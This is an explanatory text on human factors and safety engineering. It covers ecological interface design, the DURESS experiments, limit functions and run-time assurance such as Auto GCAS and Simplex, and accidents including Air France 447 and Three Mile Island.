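Designers can't write an alert for every wrong diagnosis because they can't foresee them all. The engineer Kim Vicente worked with Rasmussen on *ecological interface design*, a way to design displays without having to predict every wrong diagnosis. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies how people and animals perceive their surroundings. A person can see that a chair is fit to sit on without measuring it, and Vicente and Rasmussen wanted operators to see a plant's possibilities and limits just as directly.

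Traditional control rooms give each sensor its own indicator. To show the problem, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, imagine someone tying their shoelaces by typing commands to two robotic arms, guided only by 15 dials showing the positions of the laces, the arms and the shoe. This everyday task would become extremely difficult, and a broken lace would be hard to notice.

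The approach is meant mainly for events that nobody anticipated. Operators handle familiar events from experience, and designers can provide procedures or automatic controls for rare events they foresee. When an event is both unfamiliar and unforeseen, operators have to improvise. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) describes a review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, which found that the errors behind them arose when people faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

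Vicente and Rasmussen propose displaying the plant's constraints, which are the relationships that hold when it is working properly. Some come from the laws of physics and others from the plant's purpose and equipment. A fault breaks at least one of these relationships, so operators can see from the display that something is wrong even when the fault is unfamiliar.

### DURESS, a plant with two tanks

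Vicente and others have tested the idea with DURESS, a computer simulation. Two streams of water, each with its own pump, can supply either of two tanks. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting a demand for water from each. The controls are two pumps, eight valves and two heaters, so there are many ways to reach the same result.

The designer starts with a *work domain analysis*, which describes the same plant at several levels of abstraction.

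| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Supply the required water at 40 °C and 20 °C |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Water and heat entering, leaving and stored in each tank |
| Generalized function | Basic processes | Flow through the pipes and heating |
| Physical function | Components and their settings | Pumps, valves and heaters |
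| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each component is |

Operators can look one level up to see why a valve is open, and look down to see how to supply more hot water.

Traditional displays tend to leave out the middle levels. If *V* is the volume of water in a tank, it changes according to

**rate of change of *V* = inflow − outflow.**

The heat needed to hold a steady temperature is proportional to the flow times the difference between the target and incoming water temperatures. If the water came in at 10 °C, each litre would have to warm by 30 degrees for the hot tank and 10 for the cool tank, so the hot tank would need three times as much heat per litre. An operator who sees only valve and heater settings has to work this out or learn it by trial and error.

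Vicente and Rasmussen then give three principles for presenting the information, one for each kind of behaviour:

1. To support skill-based behaviour, let operators act directly on the display, with movements that match what they see. They might drag a valve's setting up or down on the picture of the valve.
2. To support rule-based behaviour, make each cue correspond consistently to one constraint. A line joining a tank's inflow to its outflow could stand upright when the two are equal and lean when they are not.
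3. To support knowledge-based behaviour, show the plant at its different levels of abstraction, so that operators can reason with the display and don't have to keep the whole model in their heads.

The display in the Strasbourg crash broke the second principle, because "3.3" could mean either an angle or a vertical speed. By contrast, a leaning line in DURESS always means the volume is changing. Even an operator who knows only that the line should be upright will do the right thing when the volume has to stay constant.

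The three principles also serve a more general aim, that the display should never force people to reason harder than the task requires. An experienced operator can control the tanks mostly by eye and reason about energy when something unusual happens.

### What two operators see when a tank leaks

Suppose 8 litres per second flow into a tank and 5 flow out through the outlet, but the level stays constant because the other 3 leak out. On a traditional display, all three readings look normal. An operator who remembers a faulty level gauge may distrust the level reading, while another may suspect a flow meter. A third may not notice anything wrong.

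An ecological display would show a line whose slope indicates that the tank should be gaining 3 litres per second, next to a level that isn't rising. The first two operators could still disagree about the cause, but everyone would have the same evidence that 3 litres per second were unaccounted for. They could agree to keep the tank from running dry before they knew the cause.

An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from the new picture, since all three numbers were already on the screen. Moses and Shamo's test of what an operator can know would therefore give the same result for both displays. But a real operator managing two tanks may never do the subtraction.

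### What the experiments found

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study in which Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente compared an ecological display with a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Participants started up a version of the DURESS plant, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults.

In *Designing for Adaptation to Novelty and Change*, Hajdukiewicz and Vicente include this research among several fault experiments that consistently found better performance with ecological displays. They also point out that such experiments have a weakness, because the same fault can be harder for some participants than for others. A broken pump may be a serious problem for one participant and go unnoticed by another who isn't using it.

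They therefore ran an experiment in which everyone faced the same changes. Sixteen engineering students each spent about 25 hours on 80 trials. Eight students used a traditional diagram and eight used an ecological display. In each trial, they had to start the plant and hold four targets for five minutes. For the last 20 trials, the experimenters changed how quickly all the components responded, from ten times faster than normal to ten times slower.

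The table shows how much longer each group took in those trials than in matching trials under normal conditions.

| Measure | Traditional display | Ecological display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the trial | 43% longer | 24% longer |
| Time to reach all four targets | 99% longer | 93% longer |
| Time to settle after reaching them | 112% longer | 58% longer |

The ecological display made little difference to how quickly people first reached the targets. It helped mainly afterwards, when they had to stop the temperatures and flows from swinging.

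Hajdukiewicz and Vicente ran a second experiment to find out whether the extra information or its graphic form mattered more. Most people adapted less well when either was missing, although a minority made up for it by careful reasoning.

Professional operators have also tried ecological displays. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin describe a four-month trial with six licensed operators on the full simulator of the Leningrad nuclear power plant. *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* reports that an ecological display by Anokhin and others reduced errors, reaction time and workload in nuclear plant monitoring. In *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*, experienced army officers did significantly better with an ecological display on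 six of seven measures.

Ecological displays may help drivers too. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* describes an experiment by Lee and others in which such a display made drivers' judgements more accurate and more confident, and helped them understand a situation faster when they could see it only briefly. The gain in accuracy matters because the Kegworth pilots were also confident when they shut down the wrong engine.

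*Integrated System Design* lists further controlled experiments in fields such as neonatal intensive care and aviation, so the benefits are not limited to water tanks. However, the results are hard to combine because designers have applied the method in different ways, as McIlroy and Stanton (2015) found in a review of its applications. Two displays may both be called "ecological" but have been designed quite differently.

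### Do the displays make operators more alike?

A display can improve operators' average performance without reducing the differences between them. Because a minority of operators can account for most of the risk, it matters more whether the display helps those who would have done worst.

The DURESS experiment gives some evidence that ecological displays help different operators reach the same judgement. When the components' behaviour changed, completion times varied more in the group with the traditional display. This is probably because only operators who were good at analytical reasoning could work out what that display left out, while the ecological display let everyone see it. But eight people per group are too few to measure the spread precisely.

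Another DURESS study suggests that some people benefit more than others from an ecological display. In *Making the most of ecological interface design*, Torenvliet, Jamieson and Vicente (2000) looked for the best predictors of performance among people's background, display, instructions and scores on two tests of cognitive style. The strongest and most consistent predictor was an ecological display combined with a high "holist" score. Holists tend to think about how the parts of a whole relate to one another, which is the kind of information the display adds.

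An ecological display could widen the gap between operators even while everyone improves. Suppose, with invented figures, that holists take 10 minutes over a task with the old display and other operators take 11. If an ecological display cuts this to 6 minutes for holists and 9 for the others, the average falls from 10.5 to 7.5 minutes (with equal numbers of each), but the gap grows from one minute to three. Torenvliet and colleagues did not report that ecological displays harm anyone.

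They suggest that their result has implications for choosing operators. An employer that hired only holists would get more out of the display, but its operators' mental models would be more likely to share the same gaps.

People can also use the same display in different ways. In the experiment by Borst and colleagues, 16 students learned five rules for keeping aircraft apart. Half of them also trained with a display that showed which speeds and headings would bring an aircraft into conflict with another. After two days, with the display removed, the groups did not differ significantly at detecting and resolving conflicts. But the students who had trained with the display did more laborious reasoning and thought more about other goals, such as efficient routes.

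Borst and colleagues warn that some people may use such a display only as a shortcut. A student might learn to move the aircraft's speed arrow out of the marked conflict zone without asking why the zone is there. The student could then steer a slow aircraft in front of a fast one when passing behind would be better. In the earlier six-month research, too, some students did not reflect on what the display showed and gained only shallow knowledge. Borst and colleagues taught the rules alongside the display partly to reduce such differences.

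There is therefore good evidence that ecological displays improve average performance, but weaker evidence that they reduce differences between operators when conditions change, so a designer should not assume that they will make all operators think alike.

### Objections to ecological displays

An ecological display depends on accurate sensors. If a flow meter reads 3 litres per second too high, the display will suggest a leak that doesn't exist. Even if each meter is accurate to within 2%, the 8-litre inflow reading could be wrong by 0.16 litres per second and the 5-litre outflow reading by 0.10. Together, these errors could hide a leak of 0.25 litres per second.

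When a display shows conflicting readings, operators can at least see the conflict. The risk is greater when the display calculates a value that no sensor measures, because a smooth graphic can make the calculation look like a fact. An infusion pump set to the wrong drug strength, for example, would still show a convincing flow in mg/h. Designers can reduce this risk by showing calculated values in a different form from measured ones and, where possible, comparing them with an independent measurement.

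The extra levels also take up space and can clutter the display. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, based on interviews with nuclear plant operators, lists crowded panels and important data buried several layers down among the main sources of stress. It also cites evidence that people decide less accurately and respond more slowly when an interface becomes too complex. One good graphic can replace several dials, but designers often aren't free to remove the dials. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) explains that aircraft instruments and pilot training are so standardised that a new display must at first be added alongside the old ones.

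A pilot also has to handle tasks on different timescales, from avoiding a mountain within seconds to managing fuel over several hours. Van Paassen and colleagues note that most ecological displays for vehicles support only one timescale, and that nobody has yet designed one that combines several.

The designer may also leave out a constraint. If nobody had included a pump's temperature in the DURESS display, the display would look normal while the pump overheated. Vicente and Rasmussen replace a list of foreseeable events with a list of constraints, and either list can be incomplete. In a physical plant, the list of constraints still has an advantage because the conservation of mass and energy applies to every fault, including those nobody imagined. There is no equally reliable law to display where people's intentions and habits determine what happens, as with truck drivers heading for a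 closed terminal.

### Should each operator have a different display?

If some displays suit certain people better, software could adapt the display to each person, but it would first need information about that person. A computing group at the University of British Columbia lists tests for traits that may affect how people use visual information. One paper test, which measures how quickly people compare shapes and symbols, takes a minute and a half. The group has also tried to predict such traits from people's eye movements and how they use the software.

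Sorting people into types is harder than it sounds. In *Diversity in Field-Articulation and Its Implications for Human-Computer Interface Design*, Salvendy and Stanney tested the spatial, visual and verbal ability of 74 people. They chose 12 with low spatial ability who rely on words and 12 with high spatial ability who rely on images, then compared a conventional menu with two layouts meant to help the first group. A real workforce would also include people like the 50 they did not choose.

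How people use a system can also be a poor guide to the help they want. *Cognitive styles within an exploratory search system for digital libraries* reports that people's behaviour matched the strengths of their cognitive style, but they gave positive feedback on functions that supported their weaknesses. Software that only gave people more of what they used most might therefore remove help they valued. Szalma also says designers should consider differences in motivation and emotional state, which can change during a single shift.

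Adapting the display to each user causes another problem when operators work together. Two people at one console check each other's work by pointing at the screen and talking about what they see. If one sees a leaning line and the other a column of numbers, the second won't know what "it's starting to lean" means. When a nurse takes over a pump from a colleague, the screen may change with the user, preventing a quick comparison that would have revealed a mistake.

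Different displays, like different mental models, may help two operators notice different faults. But the operators can correct each other only if they can tell whether they disagree about the plant or are just seeing the same information displayed differently.

The designer also has more to check. With four versions of a display, the designer has to test each version individually and consider ten pairings of two operators, including pairs who have the same version. If the software switches between versions by itself, it adds modes to the system and creates new opportunities for automation surprise.

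A reasonable compromise is to give all operators the same core display and let each of them add to it. The limits, alarms, units and current mode should keep the same form and position for every operator. On the infusion pump, every nurse would see the flow in mg/h next to the patient's maximum. A nurse who finds trends easier to follow could add a graph of the past hour. A colleague taking over could ignore the graph and still find the dose in its usual place.

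## Limiting what any single action can do

A tired nurse may start an infusion pump at five times the ordered dose without looking at the screen, even if it shows the rate in mg/h. The designer can reduce the harm by changing how the pump responds to a dangerous command. The response can range from displaying a message to taking control.

### Eight ways to respond

In the table, a nurse is about to start an infusion at 50 mg/h for a patient whose maximum is 15 mg/h. The responses run roughly from weakest to strongest.

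| Response | On the pump | Whom it protects | Cost to a nurse who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message says the rate is above the maximum | Nurses who would change the rate if they noticed it | A moment's distraction |
| Confirmation | The nurse must confirm the rate | Nurses who read the question and know a wrong dose is possible | An extra key press each time |
| Undo | One key restores the previous rate | Anyone who discovers the mistake early enough | Almost nothing |
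| Delay | The pump waits two minutes before starting | Nurses who learn of the mistake within two minutes | The patient waits for relief |
| Interlock | The pump won't start until the nurse has chosen a unit | Anyone who would have skipped that step | An extra step, and no infusion if the unit key breaks |
| Resistance | The nurse must hold a key down for five seconds to exceed 15 mg/h | Nurses who are unsure or pressed the wrong key | Five seconds |
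| Hard limit | The pump never delivers more than 15 mg/h | Everyone, whatever they believe | No larger dose, even if the patient needs one |
| Automatic takeover | The pump stops if the patient's breathing slows | Everyone, including a nurse who does nothing | The pump may stop when the patient is well |

The wording of a confirmation prompt can determine which operators it protects. A nurse who has only ever used milligrams might type 10, meaning 10 mg/h, when the pump is set to mL/h and 10 mL/h delivers 50 mg/h. She will answer yes to "Start at 10?" because she intends to start at 10. The prompt "Start at 50 mg/h?" gives her a reason to stop, at least until the question becomes routine.

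Undo and delay help people who are wrong at first but find out in time. Undo works for a typed setting, but not for a drug that has already entered a vein.

An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. Moses and Shamo's repair for the Therac-25 was an interlock, as is the A320's block on reverse thrust. At Warsaw, that block delayed a crew who were right to use reverse thrust.

A hard limit only restricts commands that someone gives, so it can't help when an operator's mistake is failing to act. Of the measures above it in the table, only a warning can help, and only if the operator heeds it. For those cases, the designer needs an automatic takeover.

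### States from which the machine can still recover

The pump's limit is simple because the pump can cut the flow at once. A car takes time to stop, so its limit must act before the car reaches the obstacle, and the designer has to work out how early.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The *safe set* contains only those from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in the safe set because it can't brake in time.

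In the notation of the tolerance requirement, a safe set *K* contains no state in *U*, and for each state *x* in *K* the machine has a fallback action *b*(*x*) that keeps the system in *K* whatever disturbance in *D* occurs. The limit function is then a filter between the operator and the machine:

**carry out the operator's action *a* if *f*(*x*, *a*, *d*) is in *K* for every disturbance *d* in *D*; otherwise carry out *b*(*x*).**

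If the system starts in *K*, the next state is in *K* whichever branch the filter takes, and so is every state after it, so the system never reaches *U*. The argument doesn't use the operator's mental model *m*, so it holds for every *m*.

The guarantee depends on *f*, *D* and the measurement of *x*, so it fails if the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed or the sensor is wrong.

Designers can rarely calculate the largest possible safe set for a complicated machine, so they use a smaller one. This is still safe, but the filter will sometimes block a harmless action, which hinders operators who were right to try it.

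The machine can check as it runs that its fallback would still work, instead of mapping the whole set of safe states in advance. It repeatedly simulates the fallback from its present state and intervenes just before the fallback would no longer end safely. A safe end could be a standstill for a car, or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane that can't stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues note that these predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run.

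### Three drivers and a stopped lorry

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². Its braking distance from speed *v* with deceleration *a* is *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 m. The car also covers 20 m for every second the driver takes to react. The reaction times below are illustrative.

| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Latest useful warning | Result of a warning at 75 m |
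|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 14 m | 54 m | Stops 21 m short |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 70 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 3 s | 60 m | 100 m | Hits the lorry at about 16 m/s |

A designer could move the warning to 100 m, but the quickest driver would then hear it 46 m before needing it. In ordinary traffic, many of the vehicles ahead would have moved off by then, and drivers who hear too many needless warnings may start to ignore them.

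If automatic braking with a delay of 0.2 s triggers whenever the distance to the obstacle falls to 0.2*v* + *v*²/10, it acts at 44 m for a car still travelling at 20 m/s, which allows 4 m to respond and 40 m to stop. The first two drivers are already braking by then and never notice it. The third driver stops just short of the lorry, so a real system would trigger a little earlier to leave a margin. The outcome is the same whether this driver was looking at a phone, misunderstood the warning or expected the car to brake by itself.

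The drawback is that the car brakes hard at 44 m even when the driver planned to change lanes at 35 m and was right that there was room to pass.

The result also depends on the sensor, which the warning and the automatic brakes share, so one fault can weaken both protections. If the sensor overestimates the distance to the lorry by 10 m, the automatic brakes come on at 34 m and the third driver hits the lorry at 10 m/s. The warning comes at 65 m, so the second driver hits the lorry too, at about 7 m/s.

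A slippery road is worse. If the tyres can provide only 2.5 m/s² of braking, stopping takes 80 m and all three drivers hit the lorry, at roughly 10, 13 and 14 m/s. This can happen even when the system's sensors work perfectly, because its designer assumed a dry road.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

Engineers call this kind of filter *run-time assurance*, because it checks safety while the system is running. One common form is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating engineering work, traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. The architecture has a high-performance controller that is not fully verified, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that switches to the simpler one when the system nears the edge of its safe set. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a version in which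 the module predicts the state one time step ahead and switches if that state would be unsafe.

Most research uses Simplex to contain complicated software, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that the unverified controller can also be a human operator. The proof doesn't depend on how that controller decides, so engineers needn't repeat it when the controller changes. A new nurse, or an experienced one who has forgotten a rule, therefore doesn't invalidate the proof.

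Recent work has tried to keep safe sets that are too small from restricting the unverified controller unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) work with mobile robots that follow a path. Their system gives the unverified controller more freedom by calculating a safe region for the robot's current circumstances and choosing among several fallback controllers. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when the unverified controller had learned to drive by imitation. They also note that using filters to adjust commands continuously, instead of switching controllers, can make the controls chatter, or jump rapidly back and forth.

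GURU lists earlier uses of Simplex in flight control and, in 2024 and 2025, in spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends Simplex for machines with learned components because tests before deployment can't cover every situation they will meet.

However, a vehicle can avoid collisions and still fail to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises existing filters for concentrating on the vehicle's immediate safety, when a manoeuvre they permit may leave it without enough fuel or time to reach its destination. Similarly, a pump that stopped at every doubtful reading would prevent overdoses but leave patients in pain.

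Unlike software, people also notice when the machine overrules them and change how they work. Hobbs and colleagues therefore ask whether the operator can switch the filter off, whether its actions are transparent, and how to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The designer must also decide when the filter gives control back. A *latched* system keeps control until a stated condition holds, while an *unlatched* one returns it as soon as the state is safe. Either way, the operator needs to know whether the filter is in control, or it becomes another source of mode confusion.

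### The fighter that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to warnings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

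Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to the U.S. Air Force, as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the system abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the guide to an open-source version, lists the system's requirements in order of priority:

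1. Do no harm. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, since it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. It acts only when a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

The system's purpose ranks last because fighter pilots fly low deliberately, and pilots who keep getting needless recoveries, which engineers call nuisance fly-ups, will turn the system off. A needless recovery could also disorient a pilot. The order therefore protects pilots whose judgment is right, but it allows some crashes the system might have prevented.

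Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. Auto GCAS has a good record of preventing these crashes. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 13 pilots in 12 saves. Neither page is dated. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is expanding and upgrading the system on the F-16.

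The failures are harder to count. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, and the FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had none in about the first eight years after installation. Both claims come from organisations that develop such systems, and neither includes the number of needless recoveries. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* explains that the system also depends on GPS and the terrain map, so it can't be expected to avoid something missing from the map.

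Some people have died in aircraft without Auto GCAS. *Could a fighter jet software upgrade have saved this pilot's life* (Marine Corps Times, 2024) reports that aviators who had used the system thought it would have prevented the crash that killed Bullock, a US Navy pilot. The Naval Safety Command would not say whether its investigation reached the same conclusion.

The same design doesn't transfer directly to other aircraft. A fighter can climb steeply enough for one escape manoeuvre to work almost anywhere, but a small civilian aeroplane may have to turn away. FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft therefore chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. An evaluation of a small-aircraft version, done for the FAA, measured protection and nuisance separately, which is sensible because a designer can improve either one by making the other worse.

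### Hard limits or heavy controls?

Auto GCAS normally does not interfere with the pilot, who can override it. Airliners with electronic controls have limits that apply throughout the flight, and the two main manufacturers disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed them.

On an Airbus A330, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers limit the aircraft's pitch, bank, speed, load and angle of attack. With these limits active, the aircraft can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

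A hard limit can help pilots who understand the situation correctly as well as those who misread it. The case for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot can pull back as hard as possible and immediately get the most the aircraft can safely give. With heavy controls, the same pilot has to feel for the limit while trying to avoid a mountain. BEA notes that electronic controls and load limits also help prevent structural damage during a forceful recovery from a dive.

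The case for Boeing's approach is that pilots should have the final say, because they may know something the designers did not foresee. In 1985, for example, the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a dive at about twice the load the aircraft was designed for. This badly damaged the aircraft, but they avoided hitting the sea and landed it.

The two designs protect against different mental models. Heavy controls are enough for a pilot who has drifted into a steep bank without noticing, because the resistance alerts the pilot. They help much less if the pilot is sure the steep bank is necessary or mistakes the resistance for a fault. At Nagoya, the A300 crew kept pushing against automation they could not overcome. Airbus's limits would restrain the pilot in both cases, but the pilot cannot override them if the computer is wrong.

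Accident records can't settle the argument, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many ways besides their limits. A reasonable test for allowing an override is whether operators could know something important that the sensors miss and would have time to act on it. The pilots at Warsaw could tell they were on the ground and would have benefited from a way to override the interlock, but an unconscious pilot couldn't use one.

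### Air France 447

Operators can come to depend on a limit that works well, only to lose it when its sensors fail. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the flight deck to rest. The airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed.

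The A330 has three airspeed systems, and its flight control computers use the middle value. If one reading differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average those two. If those two also disagree, or the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to a different set of rules called *alternate law*. This works well when one probe is bad, but ice can block several at once. BEA calculates that icing could make an aircraft flying at 272 knots show only 97 knots.

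The autopilot disconnected and the controls went into alternate law, which has no protection against stalling. The computers were designed to do this when the airspeed readings they needed became unreliable.

One copilot said they had lost the speeds and read out that the aircraft was in alternate law. The other, while trying to level the wings, pulled the nose up steeply. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they recognised that the airspeed was unreliable but did not carry out the checklist for it. The aircraft climbed and stalled. When the captain returned a minute and a half after the airspeed fault, the crew had not worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the fault, and everyone on board died.

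Holding the stick back is safe in normal law but can be fatal in alternate law. A pilot whose mental model merges the two has no reason to act differently, as Moray's account predicts. The A330 also has little margin in cruise, where it flies about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning. In normal law, the computers protect that margin for the pilot.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, but none of the pilots mentioned it, possibly because they feared they were flying too fast. BEA found that pilots regard excessive speed as a serious risk, partly because of training based on older aircraft, and that they never practise going well beyond the speed limit. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is too fast will want to raise the nose, while one who recognises a stall will want to lower it.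 The flight deck had no direct display of the angle of attack to show them which was right.

The stall warning could also mislead the pilots. It stops when all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors may be unreliable in such slow airflow and the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. In a deep enough stall, a pilot who correctly lowers the nose and gains speed can bring the warning back, while one who makes the mistake of pulling up can silence it.

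Auto GCAS also switches itself off when its sensor data seem unreliable, but this is less dangerous because pilots don't normally fly up to its limit and wait for it to act. If operators routinely depend on a limit, the designer has to treat its loss as a disturbance in *D* and check the design without it. For example, the aircraft might keep a cruder limit that uses different sensors, or show plainly what the pilot must now avoid, since reading out "alternate law" helps only pilots who remember what it means.

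### Whose model should the machine trust?

The main objection to limit functions is that they only move trust from the operator's model of the system to the designer's. Designers have assumed that a landed aircraft would have its weight on both wheels, that the road would be dry, or, for the 737 MAX's automatic trim, that one sensor would be right.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that an operator would cause an accident without the limit, and *c* the share of those accidents that the limit prevents. Let *e* be the chance that the limit causes an accident when the operator would have acted correctly. The limit makes the system safer if

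***q* × *c* > (1 − *q*) × *e*.**

In the earlier illustration, the average chance of failure was about 0.0005 per demand, but only 0.00001 for 95% of operators. If a limit prevents 99% of accidents but causes an accident in one in 10,000 demands, the average risk falls about fivefold, to roughly 0.0001. Yet the risk rises tenfold for the reliable 95%, who would be right to complain that the limit makes their own work more dangerous. Auto GCAS's "do no harm" rule addresses this complaint by keeping *e*, the rate of accidents the limit causes, very low, even though *c*, the share of accidents it prevents, falls as well.

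A designer's mistakes are also more uniform than operators'. Two nurses may misunderstand a pump differently, and one may catch the other's error, but a fault in the pump's software is in every pump of that model. GURU cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about several digital systems failing together is software faults shared by all identical copies. The usual defence is backup systems of a different design.

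An advantage of limits is that the designer's model can be far smaller and easier to check than the operators' models. Automatic braking depends on distance, speed and road grip, not on what drivers believe. Engineers can write these assumptions down, test them on ice and correct an error in every car at once, which they can't do with the beliefs of a million drivers.

This advantage disappears if the designer doesn't do the checking. According to *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), a position paper, the safety case for a Simplex system must identify anything the normal controller and the fallback share, such as a sensor, a processor or a power supply. It must also show that the decision module detects danger early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

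The objection is therefore a good reason to limit as little as possible and to check the limit's measurements independently, but operators still need protection. A doctor who wants a dose above the pump's 15 mg/h limit can still change the maximum. Before relying on the limit, the hospital should have the pump read the drug's strength from the syringe's barcode and have a pharmacist test a sample from the batch in case the label is wrong.

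## Writing procedures that work without a correct diagnosis

A hospital could write a single rule that if a patient on a painkiller pump is hard to wake and takes fewer than, say, eight breaths a minute, the nurse should stop the pump and call the doctor. A nurse who suspects an overdose and a nurse who suspects a slow recovery from anaesthetic would then both stop the pump. If the hospital wrote a separate procedure for each cause, nurses would have to decide which one applied, and those who judged the patient differently would do different things.

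The nuclear industry adopted procedures that work without a correct diagnosis after a 1979 accident in which a trained crew misunderstood the state of their reactor for more than two hours.

### Three Mile Island

In a pressurized water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. The *pressurizer*, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top, keeps the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's own water from boiling. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators used the level in this tank to judge how much water the reactor held, because no instrument measured the level around the core.

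Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the crew thought the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the crew expected that because the valve had been leaking before the accident.

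Emergency pumps began injecting water, as designed. The pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators' training had stressed never letting the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure can jump dangerously. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the injection. The valve stayed open for about two hours and twenty minutes, until someone closed a backup valve behind it. By then the core was partly uncovered, and about half of it eventually melted.

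The operators' rule that a high level in the pressurizer means plenty of water is correct as long as the pressurizer is the only place with steam. Once the pressure had dropped far enough, water boiled in the rest of the system and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. In Moray's terms, the operators' model merged a full reactor with one that was boiling dry, and cutting the injection is safe only when the reactor is full.

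Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open on their reactor, which was of a similar design, and they cut the injection when the level rose. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired a human factors firm to study the first 150 minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The crew walked through their actions in front of a full-scale photographic mock-up. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) found that it was unclear which emergency procedures applied to which situations. The procedures gave operators very little help in recognising the stuck valve or deciding when to override the injection, and no systematic way to diagnose a problem. Operators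 had spent only 5% of their training time on a simulator, where they might have practised diagnosis.

The plant's procedures were arranged by type of accident, so the crew had to identify the accident before they could find the right instructions. The procedure for a loss of coolant described pressure and pressurizer level falling together. The level was rising, so an operator had good reason not to use that procedure.

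Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from the equipment, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. That conclusion might be expected from a human factors firm. The President's Commission on the accident called inappropriate operator action the major factor, but it listed much the same causes for that action.

### Protecting functions instead of naming accidents

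The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (October 1979) identified inattention to the human element as the main deficiency in reactor safety. In *The Critical Safety Functions and Plant Operation*, Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981) thought it unwise to concentrate on better instructions for a repeat of TMI-2's stuck relief valve, since the next serious threat would be different. A safety analysis predicts the outcome of an event from what starts it, the plant's design, the plant's condition at the time, and what the operators do. If any of these differs from what the analysis assumed, the prediction becomes less reliable.

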